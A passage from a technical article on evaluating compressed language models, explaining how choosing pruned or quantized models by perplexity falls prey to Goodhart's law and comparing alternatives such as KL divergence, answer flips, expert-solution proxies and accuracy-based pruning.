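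The pruned model was usually caught in a loop. Nguyen and colleagues had the original and pruned models continue a correct solution from the middle, where the text already contained enough to identify the answer. When a model repeated an earlier paragraph, its next paragraph was also a repeat 3 percent of the time for the original model and 33 percent for the pruned one. For a model with half its weights removed, raising the limit from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens cut the share of unfinished AIME solutions from 42.5 to 12.5 percent but barely changed accuracy.

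Tests on given text did detect some of this change. Nguyen and colleagues compared the probability of repeating the last paragraph with that of moving on to the next. Over the first 32 tokens, the log-probability of moving on was higher by 15.3 nats in the original model and by 9.6 nats in the model with 60 percent of its weights removed. The gap shrank, as expected, but a gap of 9.6 nats still makes moving on about 15,000 times as probable as repeating, which indicates little about how often the model will loop. With 70 percent of the weights removed, the probability of the stop marker also fell, to about 4 percent, so the heavier damage was obvious even on given text.

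Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the looping without changing any weights. They added a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it generated text, and both the share of finished solutions and the accuracy improved. This is good evidence that some of the lost accuracy came from failing to stop rather than from an inability to solve the problem.

Accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which require the model to predict only one digit. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy from 72.5 to 29 percent, even though there was no chain of thought in which errors could build up. Retraining raised it only to 51.1 percent. The text also mostly stayed fluent after the single-layer removals that damaged Qwen's and Llama's mathematics. In one solution, a pruned model calculated that 32 chickens laying 6 eggs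 each a day produce 364 eggs (it should be 192), then multiplied 364 by 7 and got that wrong too. The first mistake, in basic arithmetic, would have made the final answer wrong even if every later step had been right.

### The wrong text

Researchers usually measure perplexity on encyclopedia articles or web pages, which contain little step-by-step reasoning. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens in a web sample are mathematical, and compression raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat without changing the loss on the others. Perplexity would rise by 1 percent on the sample, but by 172 percent on a text made up entirely of such tokens. Layer-removal experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Wee and colleagues have shown that the choice of text matters in practice.

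Perplexity on reasoning text can follow accuracy closely. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave uncompressed models worked examples of three kinds of mathematics problem and randomly deleted steps from the examples. For each version they measured the perplexity of the reasoning that a Llama 3 model then wrote, and correlated it with accuracy (positive again means agreement):

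| Task | Accuracy of Llama 3 | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Derivatives | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Time differences | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Judging by the published p-values, these correlations rest on only ten versions of the examples for linear equations and seven for time differences. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) gives some further support. It compared different ways of writing out a chain of thought for Gemma 3 4B and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between perplexity and how well they worked. A variant of perplexity that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant context had a weaker correlation, 0.60 to 0.62, so reweighting tokens does not always improve the measure.

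Both studies varied the reasoning rather than the model, so they make it plausible, but don't establish, that reasoning text would be a better basis for comparing compressed models. Mishra's experiments measured pruned models' loss on reasoning text, but the results were mixed, and some were too noisy to settle the question.

Perplexity also depends on who wrote the text. Cui and colleagues measured it on the model's own output, which could be badly misleading after pruning. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model that keeps repeating itself may have very low perplexity on a solution it never finishes.

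## What goes wrong when perplexity is used to choose a model?

People report perplexity, rank finished models by it, and use algorithms to search for the model that minimizes it. The search relies on perplexity most heavily, and an algorithm that tries many candidates tends to pick one whose perplexity makes it look better than it is.

### Reporting, ranking and searching

When a paper reports both perplexity and accuracy, readers can see where they disagree. An engineer who ranks finished compressed copies of a model by perplexity takes a bigger risk, because a misleading value can lead to the wrong choice. But if nobody selected those copies for low perplexity, perplexity's errors will make some look better and others look worse than they are, more or less at random.

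A search removes that protection. Suppose that the real accuracies of many candidates have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a proxy estimates each accuracy with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1 point. An algorithm tries some of the candidates and keeps the one with the best proxy score. The average results, in points above a typical candidate, are:

| Candidates tried | Winner's proxy score | Winner's real accuracy | Best real accuracy available | Regret |
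|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.75 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

Half of the selected model's apparent advantage is error, no matter how long the search runs. A longer search still finds better models, but it also widens the gap between the selected model and the best one available.

The search also leaves a group of finalists with nearly the same proxy score, so the proxy can't be used to choose among them. In this example, the real accuracy of candidates with identical scores varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues removed 7 layers from Llama 3.1 8B, their seven searches for low perplexity produced models with perplexities between 19.59 and 21.02, but accuracies between 57.1 and 60.3 percent. Two of the models differed by only 0.09 in perplexity but by 2.6 points in accuracy, and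 the one with the lower perplexity was less accurate.

Larger and rarer errors can make a long search worse than a short one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is badly broken in a way that raises its proxy score to 6 points above average. About 1 percent of searches over 10 candidates would include a broken one, compared with 18 percent of searches over 200. A search over 10,000 would include about ten broken candidates and would usually select one of them.

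*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a driving example of such a defect. A model that predicts human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads can have a lower average loss than one that is much better at avoiding rare hazards.

### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, Bank of England economists found an apparently stable relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it to argue for replacing direct limits on lending with changes in interest rates, but the relation broke down within a couple of years. Similar relations failed in other countries, usually for whichever measure of money the central bank had adopted as its indicator. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, who had worked on the British estimates, half-jokingly proposed a law that a pattern found in past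 data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can weaken its relation to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The *regressional* variant is the one in the table above. Their simplest model of it is

$$M = G + \text{error}$$

where *M* is the proxy and *G* is the goal. Choosing a high *M* selects partly for a high *G* and partly for a favorable error, so the goal is predictably lower than the proxy suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. It must therefore affect every search for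 low perplexity, although the size of the effect depends on how large the errors are.

In the *extremal* variant, the search reaches candidates unlike those that showed the relation. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond the data. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's correlation of 0.94 between perplexity and accuracy came from quantized models with all their layers, so it may not hold for a model missing a quarter of its layers. The clearest example in the depth-pruning data involves the task likelihood margin rather than perplexity. After a greedy search, the pruned Qwen3 8B had a better margin than the intact model, but its accuracy was 13 points lower. No search for low perplexity produced a model with better perplexity than the original.

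In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise a student's grade without teaching the student anything. Calibrating a pruning method on WikiText-2 and then measuring perplexity on WikiText-2 carries a milder version of this risk, because the method may preserve what that text requires and little else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models optimized against a learned score for their answers, predicts that causal effects would look like regressional ones in its experiments. Tables of perplexity and accuracy can't distinguish the two effects either, because they show that the measures disagree but not why.

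The *adversarial* variant requires another party with its own goals, such as a student who learns to please the grader. A pruning algorithm has no such goals. Researchers who compete to publish the lowest perplexity might create this kind of pressure, but none of the compression studies tests for it.

Goodhart's law does not always mean that optimizing a proxy makes results worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same simple model with different error distributions. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the relation between proxy and goal can reverse among the candidates with the best proxy scores. The broken candidates in the earlier example cause this reversal.

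### What choosing by perplexity cost in the depth-pruning experiments

Kim and colleagues do not report selection regret, but their published tables contain the scores needed to calculate it. Each of their six settings has 14 pruned models, seven from searches that minimized perplexity and seven from searches that minimized the margin. Suppose an engineer picks the model with the lowest average perplexity over the three text datasets. The next table shows how many accuracy points this choice loses compared with the most accurate of the 14, and how many a random choice would lose on average.

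| Model | Layers removed | Regret, lowest perplexity | Regret, random pick | Without BoolQ: lowest perplexity | Without BoolQ: random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 | 5.40 | 2.89 | 3.14 | 2.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 4.74 | 3.38 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 3.56 | 3.25 | 0.66 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 2.60 | 1.49 | 0.83 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.21 |
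| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 6.27 | 5.03 | 0.74 | 3.78 |

On all six benchmarks together, choosing by perplexity was worse than choosing at random in every setting. Its average regret was 4.1 points, compared with 2.8 for a random choice.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to perplexity. The margin searches used questions from the training sets of the same benchmarks, which gave them information about the final test that the perplexity searches lacked. In four of the six settings, the most accurate model came from a margin search, so an engineer with only ordinary text for calibration would not have had it as an option. If the choice is limited to the seven models from perplexity searches, regret is 2.0 to 3.6 points, still worse than a random pick in every setting.

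The result also depends heavily on BoolQ, the yes-or-no benchmark on which some pruned models seem to give the same answer nearly every time. Without BoolQ, the model with the lowest perplexity beats a random pick in five of the six settings, and its average regret falls to 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a random pick.

In one setting, however, the BoolQ scores seem to reflect a real loss. With 9 layers removed from Qwen3 8B, the model with the lowest perplexity (27.6) scored 45 percent on BoolQ, while the most accurate model, with a perplexity of 61.3, scored 79 percent. Always answering "yes" would give about 62 percent, so the most accurate model had kept some ability to answer these questions, and the other apparently had not. BoolQ accounts for 5.7 of the 6.3 points of regret in this setting.

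The two groups of candidates also make it possible to compare ranking with searching. The following figures are average regrets over the six settings when an engineer chooses within one group:

| Candidates | Lowest perplexity | Random pick | Without BoolQ: lowest perplexity | Without BoolQ: random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven from perplexity searches | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Seven from margin searches | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

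Perplexity worked very well for choosing among models that an algorithm had selected for their margin. The model with the lowest perplexity was the most accurate in three of the six settings and within half a point of the best accuracy in the others. Perplexity was much less useful for choosing among models selected for low perplexity, even when BoolQ was excluded.

Two things could explain this difference. The margin searches did not select for errors in perplexity, so a low value was more likely to indicate a good model. They also produced a much wider range of perplexities (from 61 to 54,071 with 9 layers removed from Qwen3 8B), which makes the models easier to rank. Both explanations fit the simple model of proxy and error, but these data can't separate them. The averages also come from only six settings.

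*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) judges how serious such a problem is by considering only candidates whose proxy score passes a threshold, then checking what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. In the strong form of the law, the average value of the goal falls. The perplexity searches nearly always gave much lower perplexities, so comparing the average accuracy of the models from the two kinds of search is a rough version of this test. With all six benchmarks included, the models from the perplexity searches were less accurate in five of the six settings. Without BoolQ, they were less accurate in only two. The evidence for the strong form therefore depends mostly on BoolQ, but the weaker claim, that a search for low perplexity misses better models, holds with or without it.

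### When the model will be retrained

After pruning a model, engineers often retrain it to recover some of the lost accuracy. They usually have to choose a pruned model before retraining, when they don't yet know which will be best afterward. Feng and colleagues tested whether the training loss right after pruning is a good guide to that choice. For language models, this loss is the logarithm of perplexity on the training text.

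They trained about 37,000 models, most of them image classifiers. For the larger networks, they picked random sets of components to remove, usually half of each layer, and retrained every pruned network. The next table reverses the sign of their tau, so a positive value means that lower loss after pruning went with higher accuracy after retraining. The last column is the anomaly ratio, the share of candidates that ended up better than the one with the lowest loss.

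| Network | Image dataset | Candidates | Tau | Anomaly ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | −0.02 | 25% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | −0.01 | 71% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 160 | −0.19 | 37% |

The loss was useless for ranking all the candidates and had mixed results for choosing one. The lowest-loss ResNet56 beat three quarters of the other candidates, while the lowest-loss VGG19 was worse than most. Each result comes from one chosen model, so luck may have played a large part.

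The loss worked much better on a tiny network for recognizing handwritten digits, where Feng and colleagues could try every possible selection. With 20 percent of one layer removed, tau was between 0.60 and 0.76, depending on the layer. With 80 percent removed, it was between −0.24 and 0.44. Removing half of all three layers at once gave a tau of only 0.14. The relation also weakened when they used harder images or made the network wider or deeper, so they blamed the growing complexity of modern tasks.

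The amount of damage may matter just as much. They also pruned ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from transformer layers, in ten ways. After pruning, the losses were between 6.98 and 7.07. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a program that gave each category an equal probability would have a loss of log 1,000, or 6.91. All ten pruned models were therefore worse than uniform guessing before retraining, and a difference of 0.09 between ruined models is unlikely to be very informative. After retraining, their accuracies were between 74.1 and 76.3 percent. This experiment is good evidence against choosing by loss when pruning has destroyed a model, but it does not test what happens after light pruning.

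Only one of the networks includes a language model. TinyLLaVA-3.1B answers questions about images, and Feng and colleagues pruned its language part in four ways. The two versions with the lowest loss after pruning (1.16 and 1.17) had slightly lower average scores after retraining than the versions with losses of 1.24 and 1.35. But the best and worst averages on five benchmarks differ by only about 0.4 points, so this result is very weak evidence about language models in general. The published averages are also too high because the paper divides the sum of five scores by four, though this barely affects the ranking.

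Feng and colleagues also found a much better predictor. They retrained each pruned model for a tenth of the usual time (for ResNet18, 3 passes through the training images instead of 30), shortened the learning-rate schedule in proportion, and then measured accuracy. Accuracy after this short run was highly correlated with accuracy after full retraining. The short run presumably works because it includes some of the model's recovery during retraining, whereas the loss right after pruning is measured before any recovery.

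They exempt methods that do not retrain the model. SparseGPT, for example, chooses which weights to remove using an approximation of the same loss-based principle, and it does better than removing the smallest weights. Their results therefore do not show that perplexity fails for quantized and pruned language models used without retraining. The results do suggest that engineers who plan to retrain a model should be wary of choosing it by perplexity beforehand, although the experiment still needs to be repeated with language models.

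### When calibration favors the proxy

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a proxy consists of a loss function and a set of data. Changing either one changes what a search will find. In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the data. They ranked the neurons in a layer by importance using one sample of text, then ranked them again using another. The two rankings had a median correlation of 0.98 when the samples came from the same collection, but 0.62 when one came from WikiText-2 and the other from PTB, another standard text collection. Some neurons kept almost the same rank, while others changed rank substantially.

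Liu and colleagues therefore designed a pruning method that uses both collections, and added it to three existing ways of scoring neurons. Average accuracy on seven commonsense benchmarks improved in 16 of 18 settings. In the other two, both with light pruning, perplexity improved but accuracy did not. With heavy pruning, both measures improved. In one version of Llama-2-7B pruned to half its size, perplexity fell from 262 to 61 and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

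Language offers a more direct test. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model should be calibrated on the language its users speak. They removed half the weights from Llama 3 and from Aya 23, a multilingual model, with both Wanda and SparseGPT. For each model and method, they made seven versions, one each calibrated on Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, and repeated the pruning five times with different samples.

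Perplexity in the target language was consistently lowest after calibration on that language. For Llama 3 8B pruned with SparseGPT, perplexity on Chinese text was 22.3 after Chinese calibration and between 31.8 and 34.7 after calibration on any other language.

Calibrating on the target language did not improve accuracy as reliably as it improved perplexity. The benchmarks covered commonsense and science questions, reading comprehension and general knowledge, mostly as multiple choice. Calibrating on the target language gave the best accuracy in 58.3 percent of comparisons for Llama 3 and 45.8 percent for Aya 23. When compared with one other calibration language at a time, it gave the better accuracy in 66.8 percent of comparisons.

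Those figures are reasonable for a proxy. With seven languages, a random choice would be best only about 14 percent of the time and would win half of the one-to-one comparisons. An engineer with no other information should still calibrate on the target language. But although doing so gave lower perplexity every time, it did not always give better answers.

Some of the failures were large. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, the Llama 3 version calibrated on Chinese scored 27.7 percent in Chinese, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The version calibrated on Russian had much higher perplexity on Chinese text but scored 45.4 percent on the same questions.

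The Llama results need caution, however. The intact Llama 3 8B scored only 42.1 percent on the English version of Belebele, and all 14 pruned versions scored higher, some by more than 25 points. Removing half of a model's weights should not improve its reading, so the test may partly measure whether a model answers in the expected form. In that case, calibration could change the score without changing the ability to read. The Aya 23 8B scores look more normal. The intact model scored 86.4 percent in English, and the pruned versions scored between 76.7 and 82.1. But for each pruning method, the choice of calibration language changed the English score by only 2 or 3 points, about the width of the margin of error.

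Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibrating on the target language preserves features specific to that language, such as its common word patterns, but does less to protect the knowledge and reasoning that a model uses in every language. Perplexity depends heavily on those word patterns. If they are right, this is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because calibrating on the target language improves perplexity partly in a way that doesn't involve the model's ability to answer questions. Kurz and colleagues also quantized Llama 3 8B with GPTQ and again found that calibrating on the target language gave reasonable accuracy but not always the best.

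### Expert ratings and learning in schools

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, studied a similar gap between proxy and target in education. They gave 16 language models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and asked them to rate aspects of the teaching. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The dataset also included an estimate of how much more or less each teacher's students had learned over the year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

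The usual way to evaluate such a model is to check whether it agrees with the experts. Hardy and Kim treated that agreement as a proxy and student learning as the target. They calculated Kendall's tau between each model's ratings and the experts' ratings, and again between the model's ratings and the learning gains. A positive value of either tau meant agreement.

The ratings of models that agreed more with the experts did not match learning gains any better, and in many cases were more negatively related to them. Someone who chose a model for its agreement with experts could therefore have picked one that gave higher ratings to lessons from which students learned less.

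Hardy and Kim tried combining models by giving more weight to those that scored well on a benchmark of teaching knowledge, and by keeping only the ratings on which several models agreed. Both approaches often made the relation between ratings and learning worse. The models' ratings were more similar to one another than to the experts' ratings, so agreement among them may have reinforced a shared mistake.

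The target in this study is much noisier than a benchmark score. Estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are imprecise, a transcript covers only part of what happens in a classroom, and all the lessons were fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics. Some smaller or older models gave ratings that tracked learning gains slightly better, but this was not clearly a sign of better judgment. Hardy and Kim found that these models often failed to follow the rating instructions, and may have responded to superficial features of the transcripts that happened to correlate with learning in this sample.

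## What can be measured instead of perplexity?

One alternative to perplexity is to measure how far a compressed model's predictions have moved from those of the dense original, which doesn't require an answer key. Others are to score the model's predictions on expert solutions or to count its correct answers. Each method needs something that perplexity doesn't, such as the dense model, worked solutions or a large set of questions.

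### Distance from the dense model

The most common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in a text it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where the dense model gives token *i* a probability of *p* and the compressed model gives it *q*. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The dense model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then 0.040 nats. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly, and evaluators average it over many positions.

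Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to each correct next token, and gains at one position can cancel losses at another. If compression lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises that of another from 0.2 to 0.4, perplexity stays the same, but the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' next-token distributions is positive at both positions.

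The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models is 0.011 nats. It is the same whichever model comes first, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The KL divergence has no upper limit, and a single token to which the compressed model assigns almost zero probability can make it very large.

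Neither number means much to a user. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) suggest adding up the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token. In the example this gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the two models could produce the same token at most 90 percent of the time. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports one minus this sum, which is the share of probability that has moved to other tokens, for a 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B. That share was 25.7 percent, even though the copy's accuracy on PIQA, a commonsense benchmark, was only 2.7 points below the original's.

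Measuring these distances requires running both models on the same text and usually storing the dense model's predictions. In *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues calculate that storing predictions for a million positions takes roughly 500 GB for a Qwen model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens at each position reduces this to less than half a gigabyte.

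### Answers that flip

A flip is a question that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. Suppose a dense model and its copy answer the same 100 questions:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model right | 65 | 5 |
| Dense model wrong | 5 | 25 |

Both models score 70 percent, but 10 percent of the answers have flipped.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* introduced this measure in 2024 and proposed reporting it alongside KL divergence. Across six quantization schemes, five chat models and seven benchmarks, accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, but every scheme except 8-bit GPTQ flipped many answers, up to 13.6 percent. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, 8-bit and 4-bit copies flipped 10 to 25 percent of answers. Measuring flips takes no more work than measuring accuracy, provided the evaluator keeps the result for each question. On MMLU, a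 broad multiple-choice exam, flips had a rank correlation of 0.981 with KL divergence.

Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils. The paper attributes this to models tending to be less confident when they are wrong, so small disturbances change wrong answers more often. Suppose a model gets half of 100 questions right. If compression changes 8 percent of its right answers, it loses 4. If compression also changes 20 percent of its wrong answers, and 40 percent of those changes produce the right answer, it gains 4. Random noise has the same effect. Adding noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B flipped 8.2 percent of its GSM8K answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

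Flips may also reveal damage that accuracy misses. When GPT-4 rated the larger models' replies in 80 two-part conversations, compressed copies with more MMLU flips tended to get lower ratings (a rank correlation of −0.75). MMLU accuracy correlated less strongly with the ratings, at 0.36. This evidence covers few models, and GPT-4 also rated some compressed smaller models above their originals.

A study from July 2026 reports a related measure, but its results are hard to interpret. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, quantized four models to between 8 and 2 bits and counted the questions that both the original and the copy got right. They call this share correctness agreement. In the table above it is 65 percent. Their highest value was 68.2 percent, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on the ARC science questions, and they describe the remaining 31.8 percent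 as flips. That remainder includes questions that both models got wrong. The correct formula is

$$\text{flips} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{dense}} + \text{accuracy}_{\text{copy}} - 2\times\text{agreement}$$

On HellaSwag, where the published figures are more consistent with each other, this gives 6.1 percent for the same copy.

Some of those flips may not come from quantization. In Rababah and colleagues' tables, Mistral's perplexity rises from 5.54 to 6.98 at 8 bits, a format that normally does almost no damage, and Vicuna-7B's HellaSwag accuracy rises from 37.4 to 48.8 percent. The original and quantized models were probably tested under different conditions. By the formula above, Llama-3.1-8B has 9.2 percent flips on HellaSwag at 8 bits and 10.2 percent at 2 bits, so most of these flips seem to have little to do with the number of bits.

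A few flips occur even without compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that computers round sums differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. An evaluator should therefore count the flips between two runs of the dense model before attributing the rest to compression.

### Is a closer copy a better one?

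A compressed model that matched the dense model exactly would have the same accuracy. But the closer of two imperfect matches isn't necessarily more accurate, because correcting the dense model's mistakes also adds to the measured distance from it.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model for programming. They measured KL divergence and perplexity on WikiText and compared them with average scores on programming, mathematics, tool use and other tasks. Here are the rank correlations, with positive values meaning that a lower divergence or perplexity went with a higher score:

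| Copies compared | Qwen: KL | Qwen: perplexity | Devstral: KL | Devstral: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (28 and 41) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Closest to the original (17 and 16) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

KL divergence was no better than perplexity in practice. Both identified badly damaged copies but could not rank the good ones. Measuring KL divergence only on the models' replies to instructions didn't help.

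The collapse is partly built in, because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the "closest" group at a point where the correlation was no longer significant. They also tried a boundary that doesn't depend on divergence, keeping every copy with at least 99 percent of the original's score. The correlations were still only 0.07 and 0.23. When they allowed a loss of 2.5 percent, the values rose to 0.55 and 0.47. This looks like range restriction, with noise in the scores making it worse. (The researchers work for ByteShape, which publishes quantized models of its own, including one in this comparison.)

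Their explanation is that accuracy depends on both the number of flips and their direction:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{flips}\times(2f-1)$$

where *f* is the share of flips that turn a wrong answer into a right one. With 10 percent flips, accuracy stays the same if *f* is 0.5 and falls by 2 points if *f* is 0.4. Among the closest copies, KL divergence predicted the number of flips well for Qwen (0.94) and moderately for Devstral (0.55), but it had no clear relation to *f*.

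Other researchers trust KL divergence more. *G²PTQ* (2026) calls it more dependable than perplexity or question-answering accuracy, partly because accuracy is noisy when the damage is small. Helcig and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL divergence across seven lightly compressed models. The findings may be compatible, since KL divergence can track how damage grows as a model loses precision and still fail to rank two nearly equal copies from different publishers.

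The evidence for Jensen–Shannon divergence is similarly mixed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance*, Khanal and Capone (2024) pruned half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B with SparseGPT. Perplexity rose by only 1.4 percent. The share of replies that exactly matched a reference answer fell by 65 percent, but it was only 2.4 percent before pruning. A more forgiving score for word overlap fell by 34 percent. As they pruned more weights, the divergence rose steadily and GPT-4's ratings of the replies fell, while perplexity hardly changed until about half the weights were gone.

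Yet the divergence seems to have ranked the two main pruning methods in the wrong order. At pruning levels up to 50 percent, SparseGPT's pruned models diverged more from the original than Wanda's did. But at 50 percent, SparseGPT's model did better on all three task scores and had lower perplexity.

A company that has already tested an application with the dense model may want a compressed copy that behaves the same way, mistakes included. Distance from the dense model measures this almost directly. For someone who wants correct answers, distance is a proxy, as perplexity is.

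### Predictions on expert solutions

A model can also read a solution that an expert has written, while the evaluator records how well it predicts each step. Because the model doesn't generate anything, this costs little more than measuring perplexity on the same number of tokens. Patel and colleagues built their library of 80 proxies this way, by combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens. Each proxy is a weighted average over the tokens of a solution:

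$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The statistic *m* might be the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, or whether the model's top prediction matches the expert's token. The weight *w* might be larger for rare tokens, or at positions where the model is uncertain. Suppose a solution has three common tokens with a weight of 0.2 each and one rare token with a weight of 0.9, and the model's top prediction matches only the common ones. The model matches 75 percent of the tokens, but its weighted score is 0.6/1.5, or 40 percent.

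Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, competitive programming, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. Three strong open models wrote the "expert" solutions, and the researchers kept the wrong ones too. They fitted each predictor to known accuracies on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The first two predictors below needed no fitting:

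| Predictor | Mean rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| One proxy | 0.54 |
| Three proxies combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 proxies combined | 0.81 |

rBridge is an earlier measure that averages the loss on a strong model's reasoning, giving more weight to tokens that the strong model considered probable. Its poor result shows that moving from web text to reasoning text isn't always enough. The gains came mostly from combining several statistics, which requires benchmark results for some of the models.

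These were different models from six families, and nobody has tested whether the method also works on compressed copies of one model. Perplexity's 0.36 is also easy to beat, because the families can have different tokenizers. Perplexity often ranks compressed copies of one model much better than that.

Another of Patel and colleagues' experiments is a little closer to compression because the candidates had the same architecture. To predict which of 25 collections of text would produce the best larger model, they used small models that other researchers had trained on those collections. The best single proxy ordered more than 85 percent of the pairs correctly. However, the target was multiple-choice accuracy, and the best proxy was not the one that worked best for reasoning models.

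Testing a model on expert solutions also misses some kinds of damage. The pruned models that Nguyen and colleagues studied predicted the end of a supplied solution well but often looped when they generated their own. Such a model could score well on a proxy that doesn't require it to generate text.

### Accuracy as the pruning criterion

The most direct alternative is to use accuracy to decide what to remove. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted each layer of Llama 3 8B in turn and measured how much accuracy the model lost on a set of questions. They then permanently removed the least useful layer and repeated the process until a quarter of the model was gone.

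They compared this with several other measures, using the same calibration data for each. The table gives average accuracy over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, first for a model pruned separately for each benchmark and then for a single model pruned for all of them:

| Measure used to choose layers | Separate models (%) | One model (%) | Average pruning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 70.0 | 70.0 | |
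| Accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 | 4.6 hours |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5 | 60.1 | 9 minutes |
| Change in output probabilities | 57.4 | 55.4 | 4.8 hours |
| Perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 | 4.6 hours |

Cosine similarity, which compares the vectors entering and leaving a layer, is much faster to compute than perplexity because one pass through the data scores every layer. Perplexity requires a separate test for each deleted layer, and computing it takes about as long as scoring listed answer options.

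Kim and colleagues' layer-removal study changed the measure and the data together, which left open how much each mattered. This experiment helps answer that question because it kept the data the same, and accuracy still beat perplexity by a wide margin. BoolQ, the yes-or-no benchmark that distorted the averages in Kim and colleagues' study, doesn't explain the result. Without it, the separate models average 65.1 percent with accuracy as the measure, 58.6 with cosine similarity and 53.8 with perplexity.

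The method depends heavily on which questions it uses. The single model in the table used a sample from the training sets of all eight benchmarks. With ARC-Easy questions alone, the average was 63.2 percent, and with C4 web text it was 50.2 percent. Cosine similarity gave about 60 percent regardless of the data.

Retraining can also make the choice of measure almost irrelevant. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models and then retrained them. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, models pruned by accuracy scored 60.5 and those pruned by cosine similarity scored 59.6. Removing layers at random was also competitive. The choice mattered more when half the layers were removed, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal. All these scores are probably a little high, because the researchers used the test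 questions to decide when to stop retraining.

### How many questions separate two models?

Accuracy has one large drawback, which is that it takes many questions to measure precisely. Suppose one copy gets 70 percent of questions right in the long run and another gets 68. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions needed:

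$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

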